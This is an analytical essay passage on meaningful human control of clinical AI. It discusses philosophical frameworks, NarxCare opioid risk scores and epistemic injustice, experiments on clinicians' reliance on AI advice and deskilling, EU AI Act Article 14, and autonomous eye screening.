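Omeljančiuk and colleagues, bioethicists in Lithuania, start from medicine rather than from a theory of responsibility. They rely on Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who held that medicine has an internal morality, meaning that its moral rules follow from its purpose, which is the good of the sick person. Illness makes people vulnerable and dependent. A doctor responds with what Pellegrino called an "act of profession", a public commitment to use her knowledge to heal the patient.

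On this view, clinical judgement means answering three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the first two. The third requires practical wisdom, the ability to see what is right in a particular case, because the answer depends on the patient's values and circumstances as well as on the evidence. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot answer the third question because it lacks moral understanding and cannot take responsibility. A doctor has a duty to consult an accurate tool, but not to defer to it.

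They distinguish the doctor's wisdom, which she has to develop herself, from meaningful human control, which is the institutional condition that lets her use it. A wise doctor in a hospital that punishes disagreement with the software has the first without the second. They derive five requirements, each of which protects something the doctor needs in order to interpret between the system and the patient:

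- Primacy of clinical judgement protects the decision. A risk score counts as evidence, and the clinician may set it aside if it conflicts with the patient's values or her own assessment.
- The prohibition of forced automation protects the room to deliberate. It should be as easy to depart from the system's output as to accept it.
- Traceability and explainability protect her access to knowledge. She must be able to recognise where an output does not fit the patient.
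- Transparency towards patients protects their part in the decision. They should know when AI contributes to their care, what it is for, and what its limits are.
- Retaining clinical authority protects the choice of tools. The hospital decides which tools to buy, but the clinician decides which of them to use for a given patient.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues contrast meaningful human control with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems. As they read it, the Act addresses whether a system is safe to operate, which developers and institutions determine largely before the doctor meets the patient. Meaningful human control concerns whether using the system is appropriate for this patient, which only the doctor can judge, in conversation with the patient. The Act also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it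 too much, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues reply that awareness does not protect against this if the workflow makes accepting the system's output the easiest option.

The prohibition of forced automation is the most practical of the five, because a hospital can measure whether it complies. Suppose a radiologist reads 200 scans a day with software that moves on automatically when she accepts its finding but requires a written reason when she disagrees. If each reason takes 40 seconds and she disagrees 30 times, disagreeing adds 20 minutes to her day that she would save by accepting every finding. Evaluators can learn from the written reasons, so the hospital should keep some of them, perhaps by asking for reasons on a random sample of all scans, including those where she agreed.

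Omeljančiuk and colleagues also hold that a patient's right to refuse treatment does not extend to limiting the clinician's choice of diagnostic or decision-support tools, a requirement that is harder to defend. It is reasonable for software that measures a tumour on a scan the patient has agreed to, but much less so for software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes, because a patient may have good reasons not to want a recording of what she tells her doctor. Under this requirement she is entitled to know about the software but apparently not to refuse it. Braun and colleagues, who want patients to help manage their own data, would give her more say.

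Giving priority to clinical judgement also creates a problem in emergencies. If a robot could stop a patient's bleeding faster than a surgeon could approve its plan, insisting on her approval would put her authority ahead of the patient's good. Because the argument starts from the patient's good, Pellegrino's theory could support letting the robot act, provided that clinicians had decided beforehand when it may.

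A similar problem arises for patients who have not yet seen a doctor. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that the decisive judgement is made when doctor and patient meet. When an institutional demand conflicts with one of their requirements, they ask whether the doctor can still act as a moral agent towards a specific patient. The man with sepsis had no such meeting, because the doctor saw other people first, partly for lack of an alert. She might have judged each of their cases very well. Omeljančiuk and colleagues do assign duties to hospital boards, professional bodies and licensing authorities, but mainly to protect clinicians' judgement once they are with a patient. A hospital that applies their five requirements would still need a rule for deciding whom the doctor sees first, and someone accountable for that rule.

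## Whose reasons a medical system should follow

Whoever writes such a rule has to decide whose reasons it will serve. Doctors may want to see the sickest patients first, patients in pain may want someone to come soon, and managers may want to staff the night with one doctor. The tracking condition leaves open who the relevant people are and which of their reasons count. Even one person's reasons can conflict, as when a patient wants to sleep undisturbed but also wants someone to notice if he gets worse.

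### From the steering wheel to the law

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, sort reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. They start with the traffic psychologist John Michon's division of driving into operational control (such as braking), tactical manoeuvres and strategic planning. They think this division sets too low a standard for control over an automated car, because a driver could count as in control just by choosing a destination. The division also covers only the driver. They therefore extend it with ideas from the philosophy of action. Michael Bratman distinguishes present intentions from longer-term plans, and Joseph Raz counts rules and norms as reasons because they coordinate people's plans.

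An intention such as braking now is at the proximal end of the scale, the plan to get home is further along, and a society's laws and values are at the distal end. Distal reasons usually come earlier than proximal ones and are more complex. Only their order matters, not the absolute distance. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars must wait about 14 minutes for it to respond, but her intention to steer is still the most proximal reason. Drivers typically hold the more proximal reasons, and designers and governments the more distal ones.

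The scale helps explain a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing the road. The car would have slowed if the driver had braked, so it responded to his proximal intentions. But it did not respond to his more distal intention to arrive safely, because it detected neither the lorry nor his failure to take over. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control if it makes the car follow the driver's general aims better. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* makes the same point about automated systems in general, which can be impeccable at proximal tracking while failing at distal tracking. Prescribing software, for example, might issue exactly the drug a doctor selects without checking whether the patient is allergic.

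To show how designers could use the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give an example with two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason unless a more distal one conflicts with it.
2. Among the reasons that the first rule allows, respond to the most proximal.

In one of their stories, John is driving home and passes an accident. He knows he should stop, but he accelerates. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because it puts the legal duty to rescue, the more distal reason, ahead of his plan to go home. They do not insist on this policy, and note that a different one could give drivers more freedom. In their view, which reasons a given system should track is a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree.

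### Four people and one prescription

Suppose a woman comes to a clinic with severe back pain after a fall. The doctor wants to prescribe opioids, which are strong painkillers that can cause addiction. The clinic's software can release the prescription or block it. Four people have reasons that bear on the decision, listed here from the most proximal to the most distal:

| Person | Reason |
| --- | --- |
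| Doctor | She intends to prescribe a five-day supply now |
| Patient | She plans to be able to lift her disabled son this week |
| Manager | He wants the clinic to prescribe fewer opioids this year |
| Regulator | She wants fewer people in the state to die of overdoses |

Under the two rules, the software would block the prescription because the doctor's intention and the patient's plan both conflict with the target set by the manager, who has never met the patient. If the software always followed the most proximal reason, this patient would get her painkillers, but so would anyone who bought a prescription from a doctor.

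The two rules work better in other cases. If a doctor orders a blood transfusion for a patient who has recorded a refusal, the law on consent is more distal than the doctor's order, and the software would rightly block the transfusion. A reason's place on the scale therefore doesn't show how important it is.

The scale is more useful for examining how the reasons relate. The manager presumably set his target to serve the regulator's aim of preventing deaths. If a five-day supply carries little risk for this patient, blocking it meets the target without serving that aim. If the regulator also wants people in pain to get treatment, as she probably does, she might side with the doctor.

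The patient's place on the scale is the least secure, because her plan can influence the software or the doctor only if somebody asks about her son, believes the answer and can act on it.

### NarxCare and its inputs

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio examine a real system in which this can go wrong. They chose a case in which only the patient can supply some of the information the doctor needs.

American states run prescription drug monitoring programmes, which are databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health), uses these databases to give each patient several three-digit risk scores. According to *Examining Bias in the Narxcare Score*, it covers the programmes of 46 states. Two particularly important inputs are whether a patient has had three or more prescribers and whether her prescriptions overlap by more than seven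 days within a month.

In *Dosing Discrimination*, Oliva (2022) reports that the company also draws on health records, court records, and histories of crime and sexual trauma. She lists payment method and distance travelled among the risk indicators. These can have innocent explanations. People in rural areas travel further for treatment, people without insurance pay cash, and someone with several illnesses may need several doctors. Oliva therefore expects the scores to be too high for poor and rural patients, among others, but trade secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing how much each input counts. The California Society of Addiction Medicine (2022), which strongly supports monitoring programmes, wrote to ask for information about the scores' components.

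Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite a study in which 20% of the patients flagged for apparently "shopping" for doctors and pharmacies had cancer. This finding shows a serious fault in one indicator, but not how often the overall score is wrong. Oliva wrote in 2022 that nobody had externally validated the scores.

*Algorithmic Opacity in Opioid Risk Scoring*, a preprint, describes an attempt to reproduce NarxCare from its technical specifications and test it on prescription and insurance data. Precision, the share of flagged patients who really have the predicted outcome, ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, against a reported benchmark of 0.75. Even at 0.32, about two in three flags were false. The reconstruction may differ from the commercial product, and precision also falls when the outcome is rare in the data, but the result is a good reason to demand an independent test of the product itself.

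### Why doctors may be afraid to overrule the score

NarxCare scores are only advisory, so a doctor may lawfully prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score. Doing so carries a legal risk, but the risk Oliva describes in her introduction is less direct than Pozzi and Santoni de Sio suggest. The US Drug Enforcement Administration searches the monitoring data for doctors who seem to prescribe too much. These doctors may face a criminal investigation, lose their licence to prescribe controlled drugs, or go to prison. Most states also require doctors to check a patient's data before prescribing, so a doctor cannot easily claim ignorance of a warning.

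Overruling one score is therefore not an offence in itself, but the resulting prescription adds to a record that investigators can search, and the doctor may not know how many are too many. Oliva gives the invented example of an army veteran who controls a painful bowel disease with an opioid. Her new doctor comes under investigation and tells her she has no choice but to stop the drug.

A doctor who prescribes also risks her career, while one who refuses is fairly safe even if the patient becomes suicidal or turns to illicit drugs. Liability normally encourages professionals to take responsibility for their decisions, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio point out that here it encourages them to leave the decision to the software. They add that the system counts as efficient if prescriptions fall, whatever happens to the patients. They draw on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that different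 areas of life have their own standards and that it is unjust to judge one by the standards of another. They argue that cost-efficiency has displaced the patient's well-being as the standard here. Oliva's history of the programmes says they were designed by and for law enforcement agencies, which suggests another source of outside standards.

Some staff may come to treat the advice as a prohibition. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, reported on a woman waiting for a scan before a hip replacement. She recalled a man telling her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics."

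### Wronged as a knower

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe what happens to such patients as epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower. The philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguishes two forms:

- Testimonial injustice: people give a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about her social group. A male doctor commits it if he discounts a woman's report of pain because he believes that women exaggerate.
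- Hermeneutical injustice: members of an oppressed group cannot make sense of or communicate an experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. Before people had the concept of postpartum depression, a new mother might have been unable to explain her condition even to a sympathetic doctor.

The main charge against NarxCare is testimonial injustice. A patient might explain that she sees three doctors because she has three illnesses, but the doctor might still treat her score as a measure of her honesty. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that better data would not solve this problem, because only the patient can provide some of the relevant facts about her life.

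But doubting a patient is not always unjust. Some people who misuse opioids lie about it, and a doctor with an accurate score might be right to trust it over a denial. The charge of unjust doubt therefore depends partly on the evidence that the score is unreliable, or on doctors giving it more weight than its accuracy justifies. It also requires prejudice, which often comes from the stigma of drug misuse. But a doctor may believe a patient and still refuse to prescribe out of fear. This is also unjust to the patient, though not because anyone doubted her testimony.

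### Three ways in which patients' reasons are lost

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio identify three constraints that keep patients' reasons out of the decision. They separate the constraints for analysis but expect them to overlap in practice.

The objectification constraint applies when clinicians treat a patient as a source of data instead of someone who can tell them things. A blood test or scan requires only that the patient lie still, and a risk score requires even less. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio retell the journalist Maia Szalavitz's account of a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. A hospital discharged her because of a high risk score without letting her explain her situation. The score turned out to include medication for her pet.

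The capacity constraint concerns patients who have lost the ability to contribute. If doctors repeatedly dismiss what a patient tells them, she may lose confidence in her own knowledge and eventually become unable to participate fully in the conversation. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio compare this to Iris Marion Young's argument that girls throw a ball differently because they absorb social expectations, not because of their biology.

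The self-silencing constraint applies to patients who could explain themselves but decide not to. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this "testimonial smothering", in which a speaker limits her testimony to what she thinks her audience can understand. A patient may confirm her symptoms but leave out how the illness affects her life because she expects the doctor to find this irrelevant. NarxCare could make this worse, because if patients learn that a history of sexual assault may raise their score, they have a reason not to mention one, even when it matters for their treatment.

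These constraints need different remedies. Asking the woman with endometriosis about her prescriptions might have been enough, but asking does little to help someone who no longer believes her answers matter. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio therefore doubt that inviting patients to take part is enough. Designers may ignore reasons that patients do not express in technical language, or use what patients tell them for the designers' own purposes. The "design justice" movement calls such participation "extractive".

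Doctors can also lose their say. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio compare them to factory workers whom managers control through an assembly line, though doctors mainly lose the ability to have their expertise taken into account.

### Does control require epistemic justice?

The argument that links epistemic justice to control has several steps:

1. A medical system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
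2. Patients and clinicians are among the relevant people.
3. A system can respond only to reasons that are available to it.
4. Epistemic injustice prevents some relevant reasons of patients and clinicians from becoming available.
5. Epistemic injustice therefore reduces meaningful human control.
6. Epistemic injustice typically depends on social structures of power.
7. To secure control, people must therefore change those structures as well as the software.

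The second step is plausible, though how much a patient needs to contribute varies. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept that a patient's testimony may matter less in radiology. The "system" in the third step includes the doctor, so it is enough if the doctor can listen to the patient and act on what they say. The software does not need to understand the patient's life story.

The fourth step needs a qualification. If the relevant reasons are normative, they are facts, and the system can take account of a fact without anyone listening to the patient. For example, if NarxCare stopped counting visits to cancer specialists, it would respond better to the needs of cancer patients who had never mentioned the problem. But no database records whether the woman with back pain would accept feeling drowsy in order to lift her son. The argument is therefore strongest for values and circumstances that only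 the patient can describe.

The evidence for the fourth step is also thin. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio quote research in which clinicians reported declining to prescribe to new patients with "worrisome" monitoring profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. They also cite studies in which clinicians often ended the conversation after seeing a problematic result, or did not tell the patient about it. Judging by their titles, these studies concern monitoring data in general, and a doctor might react the same way to a plain list of prescriptions. The support for the other two constraints is largely conjecture. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio write that a patient's growing difficulty in fighting back is "easy to imagine", and that it is "not too far-fetched" to assume that patients silence themselves. Researchers could test whether patients silence themselves by comparing what they disclose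 to doctors who see the score and to doctors who don't.

The paper's title calls epistemic justice a "condition" for control, and the strength of the fifth step depends on what that means. Elsewhere in the paper, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio call epistemic justice an "important enabler", which is more plausible than a strict requirement. If any epistemic injustice ruled out control, hardly any hospital would control its software, because some patients will always meet an unfair listener. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking as a matter of degree, and on that view more injustice means less control.

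The last step leads to large demands, including long-term public research programmes and regulation of the big technology companies. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio leave concrete proposals for decision support to future research. Lawyers have suggested more limited measures. Oliva argues that the US Food and Drug Administration should regulate the scores as medical devices, and Pendo and Oliva (2025) argue that patients can use disability law to challenge discriminatory scores. FDA regulation could force the company to show that its scores are accurate, but neither measure would make a doctor listen. States could also protect doctors who record a good reason for overruling a score.

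NarxCare is one system in one country, and its link to criminal investigations is unusual. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio expect their analysis to apply to other systems, especially where hospitals put cost-efficiency first. Their point about frightened doctors may not apply where doctors don't face prosecution, but their point about ignored testimony probably applies more widely. In the sepsis case, for example, the patient's wife might have told the staff that he was confused and not himself, and they might have trusted the low score instead.

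Hearing everyone would not end the disagreement. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio want a system's behaviour to reflect the reasons of, ideally, all the relevant people, but the clinic's software must either release the prescription or block it. Suppose the patient's sister now reports that the patient misused opioids years ago. She deserves a hearing too, and her report makes the decision harder. Responding to a reason must therefore mean giving it proper weight, even if other reasons outweigh it. Epistemic justice can prevent people from mistaking the most powerful person's reasons for the relevant ones, but it offers no method for weighing the reasons that remain.

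### When the reasons allow more than one answer

Sometimes no way of weighing the reasons would produce a single answer. Kozlovski uses the term reasons underdetermination for cases where the reasons make neither option better but don't make the two equally good either. In an example he takes from Raz, someone is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they are not exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, and for many people it would not. A medical example is the choice between an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain and a shorter life without pain.

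Underdetermination differs from the dispute at the clinic, where the manager may simply be wrong to apply his target to this patient. It can affect one person who knows all the facts and has listened to everyone, and more data or computing power would not help her.

Kozlovski argues that the proximity scale cannot solve the problem, because giving each reason a numerical "proximity value" requires a common unit for measuring reasons, and often there is none. The justice of a policy, for example, has no unit of measurement. This objection is not quite fair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that only the relative position of reasons matters, and reasons can be ordered without a unit. But the order shows only which reason is more distal, so a designer who uses it to settle a hard choice is still imposing a convention. Kozlovski adds that tracking only normative reasons, or setting moral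 limits on what a system may consider, does not help, because the remaining reasons can still leave the choice open.

Underdetermination also makes decisions harder to explain. Suppose software recommends giving a donated organ to patient A instead of patient B, when both have a good claim to it. A doctor who tells B's family that A is younger has given a real reason, but she has not explained why it outweighed the reasons in B's favour. If the software lists a precise weight for every factor, the explanation may seem more exact than the reasons are.

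Kozlovski outlines three possible remedies for future research to develop. The first is to build systems that detect such cases and refer them to a human. The second is to build in a method for choosing. Designers could make a vague standard precise, for example by defining "benefit" as additional years of life, or use the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that a person can create a new reason for an option by committing herself to it. The third is to put meaningful human control into practice without making reasons central, though he thinks tracking can hardly do without them.

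Referring the case to a human seems right for the choice between a longer life and a painless one, because the patient can make the commitment herself. But the software would have to recognise hard choices, and similar scores for two options may only reflect the model's uncertainty. If hard choices are as common as Kozlovski believes, the software would also refer a great many cases. When two patients need the same organ, neither can make the commitment for the other. A public body would have to choose a precise rule in advance, publish it and answer for it. The doctor could then tell B's family which rule decided the case, and admit that a different rule would also have been reasonable.

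## Whether clinicians can exercise such control

A doctor can tell a family which rule decided the case only if she knows the rule and would notice if the software broke it. Tracking and tracing both depend on people being able to carry out their roles. The experiments on whether clinicians can do so are mostly small, but several point to the same difficulties.

### Dividing triage between a person and a machine

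In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) simulated a hospital during a pandemic. The participant sends each arriving patient to intensive care, to a general ward or home. There are too few beds, and patients get worse while they wait for a decision.

Seven health professionals took part in the Netherlands. Four had done triage as volunteers and three worked in hospitals. Each triaged 16 patients alone and then went through three rounds with different software:

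- Advice: the software recommends a place for each patient and shows the chances of survival, and the participant decides.
- Division: the software passes the morally difficult cases to the participant and decides the rest. The participant can change this division.
- Supervision: the software decides every case using values the participant stated beforehand in a questionnaire. The participant watches but cannot overrule it.

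When the software gave advice, all seven felt responsible for the patients, and most said they had adequate control. When they divided the work with the software, most found it hard to keep an overview, because every patient it sent to intensive care took a bed that one of their own patients might need. When they only supervised the software, they felt uncomfortable and not responsible for its decisions. Some recognised their own values in those decisions, but none felt that answering the questionnaire had given them control.

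This is a problem for the accountability part of tracing. A hospital can name a supervisor who understands the software and knows that others may blame her, but she may still not regard the software's decisions as her own. That would not satisfy the stricter version that Pozzi and Santoni de Sio propose, which requires people to actually be aware of their responsibility.

Participants did little better on the knowledge part. The software offered explanations, but participants under time pressure rarely read them, though all of them called the explanations useful afterwards. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Many also changed their decision when the software's advice differed from their own view, because they assumed the advice reflected what doctors in general would do. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. The advice actually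 came from ten non-experts, whom the researchers had asked to place the same patients without any limit on beds.

The questionnaire also shows how an attempt at tracking can go wrong. The software gave a patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. It then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each of four characteristics (age, profession, gender and having children) for which the participant had stated a priority. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, and those with at least 1.5 but less than 2.5 went to the ward. If a participant favours people under 60, medical staff, women and parents, a 40-year-old female nurse with children and average symptoms scores 3 and goes to intensive care. A 70-year-old retired male teacher with no children and severe symptoms scores 2 and goes to the ward. The software has followed the participant's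 answers exactly, but the participant probably meant them to decide between patients who were equally ill.

All this is early evidence. Everyone did the rounds in the same order, so tiredness or practice may explain some of the differences, and one participant missed the round with divided work because of a technical fault. Van der Waa and colleagues propose measuring meaningful human control by people's experience of it, compliance with ethical guidelines and agreement with people's moral values. The experiment mainly explored the first of these. It can't show whether patients fared worse in the round where participants felt least in control.

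### Recognising bad advice

The participants preferred AI that gives advice, which is also how most clinical software works. When the clinician makes the final decision, her control depends on telling good advice from bad. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the research, found that clinicians performed substantially worse when the AI was wrong. Experienced clinicians trusted AI less than junior ones did, which is sensible if they need it less, but individual clinicians often could not tell which recommendations to reject.

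Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked clinicians to judge images of skin lesions, first alone, then with an AI diagnosis, and then with an explanation added. The clinicians' average trust score was 7.55 when they agreed with the AI and 4.8 when they disagreed. The difference is partly reasonable, since two agreeing opinions are usually better evidence than one. But their trust was almost the same whether the AI's stated certainty was high (6.95) or low (6.96), which is harder to defend.

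Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis that includes a reanalysis of this experiment, separates three errors:

- True conflict error: the clinician is wrong and the AI is right, but she keeps her own diagnosis.
- False conflict error: the clinician is right and the AI is wrong, but she adopts its diagnosis.
- False confirmation error: both are wrong and they agree.

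Overall accuracy hides these differences. According to Rosenbacke, the weakest quarter of the 109 clinicians improved from 50.3% correct alone to 66.6% with the AI. The 15 best fell from 87.3% to 77.1%, and recovered only to 81.5% when they also saw explanations. The experimenters' published *Reply to* this criticism confirms that the best performers made 38 wrong diagnoses with AI support and 26 without it. Part of this fall might have happened even without the AI, because when people are picked for their high scores in one round, luck will have helped some of them, and their scores will tend to drop in the next.

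True conflict errors were common too. According to the reply, the clinician was wrong and the AI right in 359 cases. When clinicians saw only the AI's diagnosis, 170 of these cases still ended in an error, and adding explanations reduced the number only to 160. Clinicians also reject a great deal of advice in ordinary practice. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues cite a finding that users ignore 49% to 96% of the medication alerts that interrupt their work. A clinician who often overrides the software therefore isn't necessarily exercising judgement, although the figure doesn't show how many of the alerts deserved attention.

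These results matter for tracking because, if the system includes the clinician, its responsiveness to the patient's condition depends partly on her ability to reject bad advice. A hospital therefore can't assume that an expert working with a fallible program will do at least as well as she would alone.

Explanations help on average. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another review, reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions. It also reports that explanations raised trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, though more trust is an improvement only where the AI is trustworthy.

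### How often agreement hides an error

False confirmation is the hardest of the three errors to notice, because nothing prompts the clinician to look again. In an experiment by Rosenbacke, 11 physicians diagnosed recurrent ear infections in ten children using data from earlier medical studies, first alone, then with an AI, and then with an AI that explained its answers. The AI was designed to be wrong in 40% of cases. False confirmation occurred in 22% of diagnoses, and the physicians questioned the shared answer in only one of 48 cases.

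A more widely quoted figure is that false confirmation affects 5% to 30% of decisions. It comes from Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite it as an empirical result. The article itself encourages this reading, because it introduces the range as the product of "preliminary empirical research" as well as simulations. But the range rests on a simple multiplication:

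false confirmation rate = (1 − AI accuracy) × (1 − physician accuracy)

If the AI and the physician are each right 80% of the time, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of cases. For the rate to reach 30%, the AI would have to be right in only 40% of cases and the physician in 50%, for example. The reviews that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite put AI accuracy between 55% and 99% and physicians' accuracy between 53% and 99%. Even the lowest of these figures give a rate of about 21%, so the top of the quoted range is higher than their evidence supports.

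The formula also assumes that the AI and the physician err independently. Often they don't, because an unusual case can mislead both. If each is right 80% of the time but they fail on exactly the same patients, the rate is 20% instead of 4%. Where many diagnoses are possible, though, two wrong answers may differ, and the disagreement serves as a warning. The true rate therefore has to be measured for each system and task.

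A false confirmation is also not always a harm that the AI caused. The physician was wrong before she consulted it and might have stayed wrong without it. The AI does harm if its agreement persuades her not to order another test or ask a colleague, because she then loses a chance to correct her mistake. The night doctor may have been in this position. If she already thought the feverish patient could wait, the missing alert would have confirmed her mistake.

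Researchers disagree about whether a physician needs a further check when the AI agrees with her. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose that she needs a second human opinion only when the AI disagrees. Karin Jongsma and Martin Sand reply that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues take a middle position. They want physicians to decide before they see the AI's answer, to receive reminders that agreement can be mistaken, and to call in a colleague when the case is uncertain or the stakes are high. Physicians in the ear infection experiment decided first, but this did not make them question false confirmations, and nobody had yet tested the reminders.

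### Losing the skill to check

Using the software for some time may make a clinician less able to supervise it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied this in 2025 with colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that in late 2021 four Polish centres introduced AI that detects such growths. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 procedures.

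Before the change, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%), and afterwards in 145 of 648 (22.4%). HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex.

The study does not establish that the doctors lost a skill. It was observational and involved a single AI system, as The Decoder notes, and something else may have changed between the two periods. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully when the AI was off. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raises this possibility and asks how much human oversight is worth if experts make less effort once AI is introduced. The two explanations call for different remedies, because practice without AI restores a skill but does little for attention.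 By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, finds a "reassuring signal" that doctors who use such software keep learning.

The result matters for tracing even if it is only partly right. A person may understand a system and accept responsibility for it when the hospital appoints her, but oversee it poorly some months later, so the hospital would have to keep testing the people as well as the software.

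### Article 14 beside tracking and tracing

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and software for emergency triage. The article's duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had come into force and delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

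Most of Article 14 has some counterpart in the 2018 framework:

| Paragraph | What it requires | Closest condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Both |
| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Tracking, for these reasons only |
| 3 | Measures fit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the user organisation | Tracing, across developer and hospital |
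| 4(a) | Overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it | Tracing, knowledge part |
| 4(b) | They can stay aware of automation bias | Tracing, knowledge part |
| 4(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | Tracing, knowledge part |
| 4(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output | Tracking, through the human |
| 4(e) | They can intervene or stop it safely | Tracking, through the human |
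| 5 | Two people confirm certain biometric identifications | Little relevance to clinics |

Article 14 covers the knowledge part of tracing well but omits the accountability part, because it does not require the overseer to understand that others may hold her responsible. It covers tracking only in part, since it gives people the power to correct a system that ignores a relevant reason but does not require the system itself to respond to such reasons. (Other articles set standards for accuracy and data, which help the system respond to facts but not to, say, a patient's wish to avoid surgery.) Article 14 also concerns what overseers are able to do, and does not require anyone to show that they do it.

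The hospital with the sepsis alert could therefore make a good case that it complies. Suppose the developer provides a manual that states the miss rate, a button to dismiss alerts and a switch to turn the software off. The hospital names the night doctor as overseer, checks that she is qualified, and gives her an hour of training that includes a slide on automation bias. She also has the authority to ignore any score, so on paper she has everything in paragraph 4.

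These powers would not have saved the patient, because there was no alert to dismiss or reverse. Monitoring would have revealed no malfunction, because the system was working as specified when it missed four cases in ten. The slide would not have given the clinician time to examine patients who had triggered no alert. A court might accept that such oversight isn't "effective" under paragraph 1, or that the hospital failed in its separate duty to support its overseers. But nothing in paragraph 4's list would prompt a hospital to check how many doctors are on duty.

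### Screening without a clinician's approval

If busy clinicians are often poor supervisors, it may be better to control some systems by other means. Diabetes can damage the retina, and treatment works best before the patient notices any symptoms. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a specialist reading the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

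No clinician approves the result, so any meaningful human control over it must come from people's earlier decisions and later checks. Van der Waa and colleagues accept that a system can be under such control when it acts alone, provided that its behaviour fits people's values and guidelines and that they experience control, for example by instructing it in advance. Participants in their study had instructed the software but did not feel in control. The 2018 definition does not require this feeling, though people who lack it may take less care.

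Tracking is easier to achieve here than on the ward. The software has one task, and the main reasons it should respond to are clear. It should help save patients' sight without sending specialists too many healthy patients. The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinal damage, and it requires staff to use a particular camera. These limits keep the software away from cases it was not built for, as separate lanes do for self-driving cars. A patient who is wrongly referred has to visit a specialist, who then examines their eyes.

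A missed case is more serious because nobody checks it. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The software catches 90 of them and wrongly refers 90 of the other 900. That leaves 820 people without a referral, including the ten it missed. The clinic could ask a specialist to read 82 of these results, or one in ten. She would find one missed case on average. If the software became worse and missed 20, she would find about two, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A single clinic therefore can't tell in time that its system is failing. The developer or a public body would have to pool samples from many clinics and have the authority to suspend the software.

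Control can lie in designers, limits and monitoring, but only if the monitoring exists. A developer who tested the system thoroughly before release but collected no results afterwards would meet the knowledge part of tracing at first, then gradually stop meeting it as cameras and patients changed. The developer would also need to accept responsibility for the missed cases. Otherwise the clinic's doctor, who never saw the images, is likely to get the blame.

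Even autonomous screening can meet Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's demand that physicians keep control, if one separates the decisions involved. The developer is responsible for the reading of the image, and the doctor is responsible for ordering the test and deciding what to do with the result. She needs to know, for instance, that the test covers only one disease and that a negative result is no reason to ignore other symptoms. If a patient reports new flashes of light, the clinic has to refer her whatever the software finds, and the camera operator has to know that.
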